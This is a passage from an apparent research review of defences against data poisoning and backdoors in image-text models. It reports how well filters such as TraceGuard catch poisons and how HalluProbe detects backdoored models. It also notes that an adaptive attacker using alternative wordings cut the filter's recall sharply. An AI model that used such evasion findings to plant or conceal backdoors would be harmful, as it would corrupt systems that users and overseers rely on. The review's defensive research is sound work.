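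TraceGuard removed 90% of the CBV poisons and all of the Shadowcast poisons. A simpler filter, which deletes examples whose text matches the image poorly, found only 7.6% of the CBV poisons, as expected if their text is correct, and none of the Shadowcast poisons. But CBV succeeded only 4.4% of the time without a defence and 6.8% after TraceGuard. Because the attack rarely worked even without a defence, its success rates cannot show whether TraceGuard stops it.

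Here too, a filter can find most of the poisons without stopping the attack. TraceGuard found 91% of the poisons from ToxicTextCLIP, an attack that works through the text, yet attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate control, Li and colleagues deleted only the poisons that the filter had found, and the attack still succeeded 79% of the time. Deleting every poison cut this to 1.6%. On another attack, MP-Nav, the filter found every poison and nearly eliminated the attack, but performance on clean inputs fell by 14 percentage points. Most of that loss cannot come from the filter's mistakes, because performance fell even further with an ideal filter that removed every poison and as many examples in total as TraceGuard.

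Most of the papers in the review test defences only on poisoned data. One study also tested TraceGuard on unpoisoned data, where it deleted 5–10% of the examples when they all came from one source and 20% when they came from several. Web collections usually mix many sources, so the 20% figure may be more realistic.

Large collections may also contain far less poison than the tests did. If TraceGuard kept its average recall and false positive rate on data with 0.01% poison, the share that Carlini and colleagues estimated would cost 60 dollars to poison, only about one in 550 of the examples it deleted would be poisoned. Its recall might also fall. When Li and colleagues reduced the share of poison for one attack, BadCLIP++, TraceGuard missed the poisons at all four rates they tried below 5%. For one attack, an adaptive attacker who used two alternative wordings cut recall from 100% to 12.7%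 and raised attack success after filtering from 1.6% to 16.5%.

*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines the finished model instead of its data. The method gives an image-text model noisy pictures and exaggerates its tendency to describe things that are not there. A backdoored model then tends to name the attacker's chosen object repeatedly. In tests with three models and six attacks, all of which change the text, the method told poisoned models from clean ones with 87.5% to 97.9% accuracy. Guo and colleagues suggest that exaggerating the false descriptions further might also expose clean-label backdoors, but they report no test of this. They think defences that watch the model in use may suit such attacks better.

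Neither study tests text-only language models, and several of the image defences would need changes to work on them. Text has no pixel values for a perturbation budget to limit or for friendly noise to alter. Free-form answers do not fall into classes, so Deep k-NN would have no labels to count and SPECTRE would have no classes to search.
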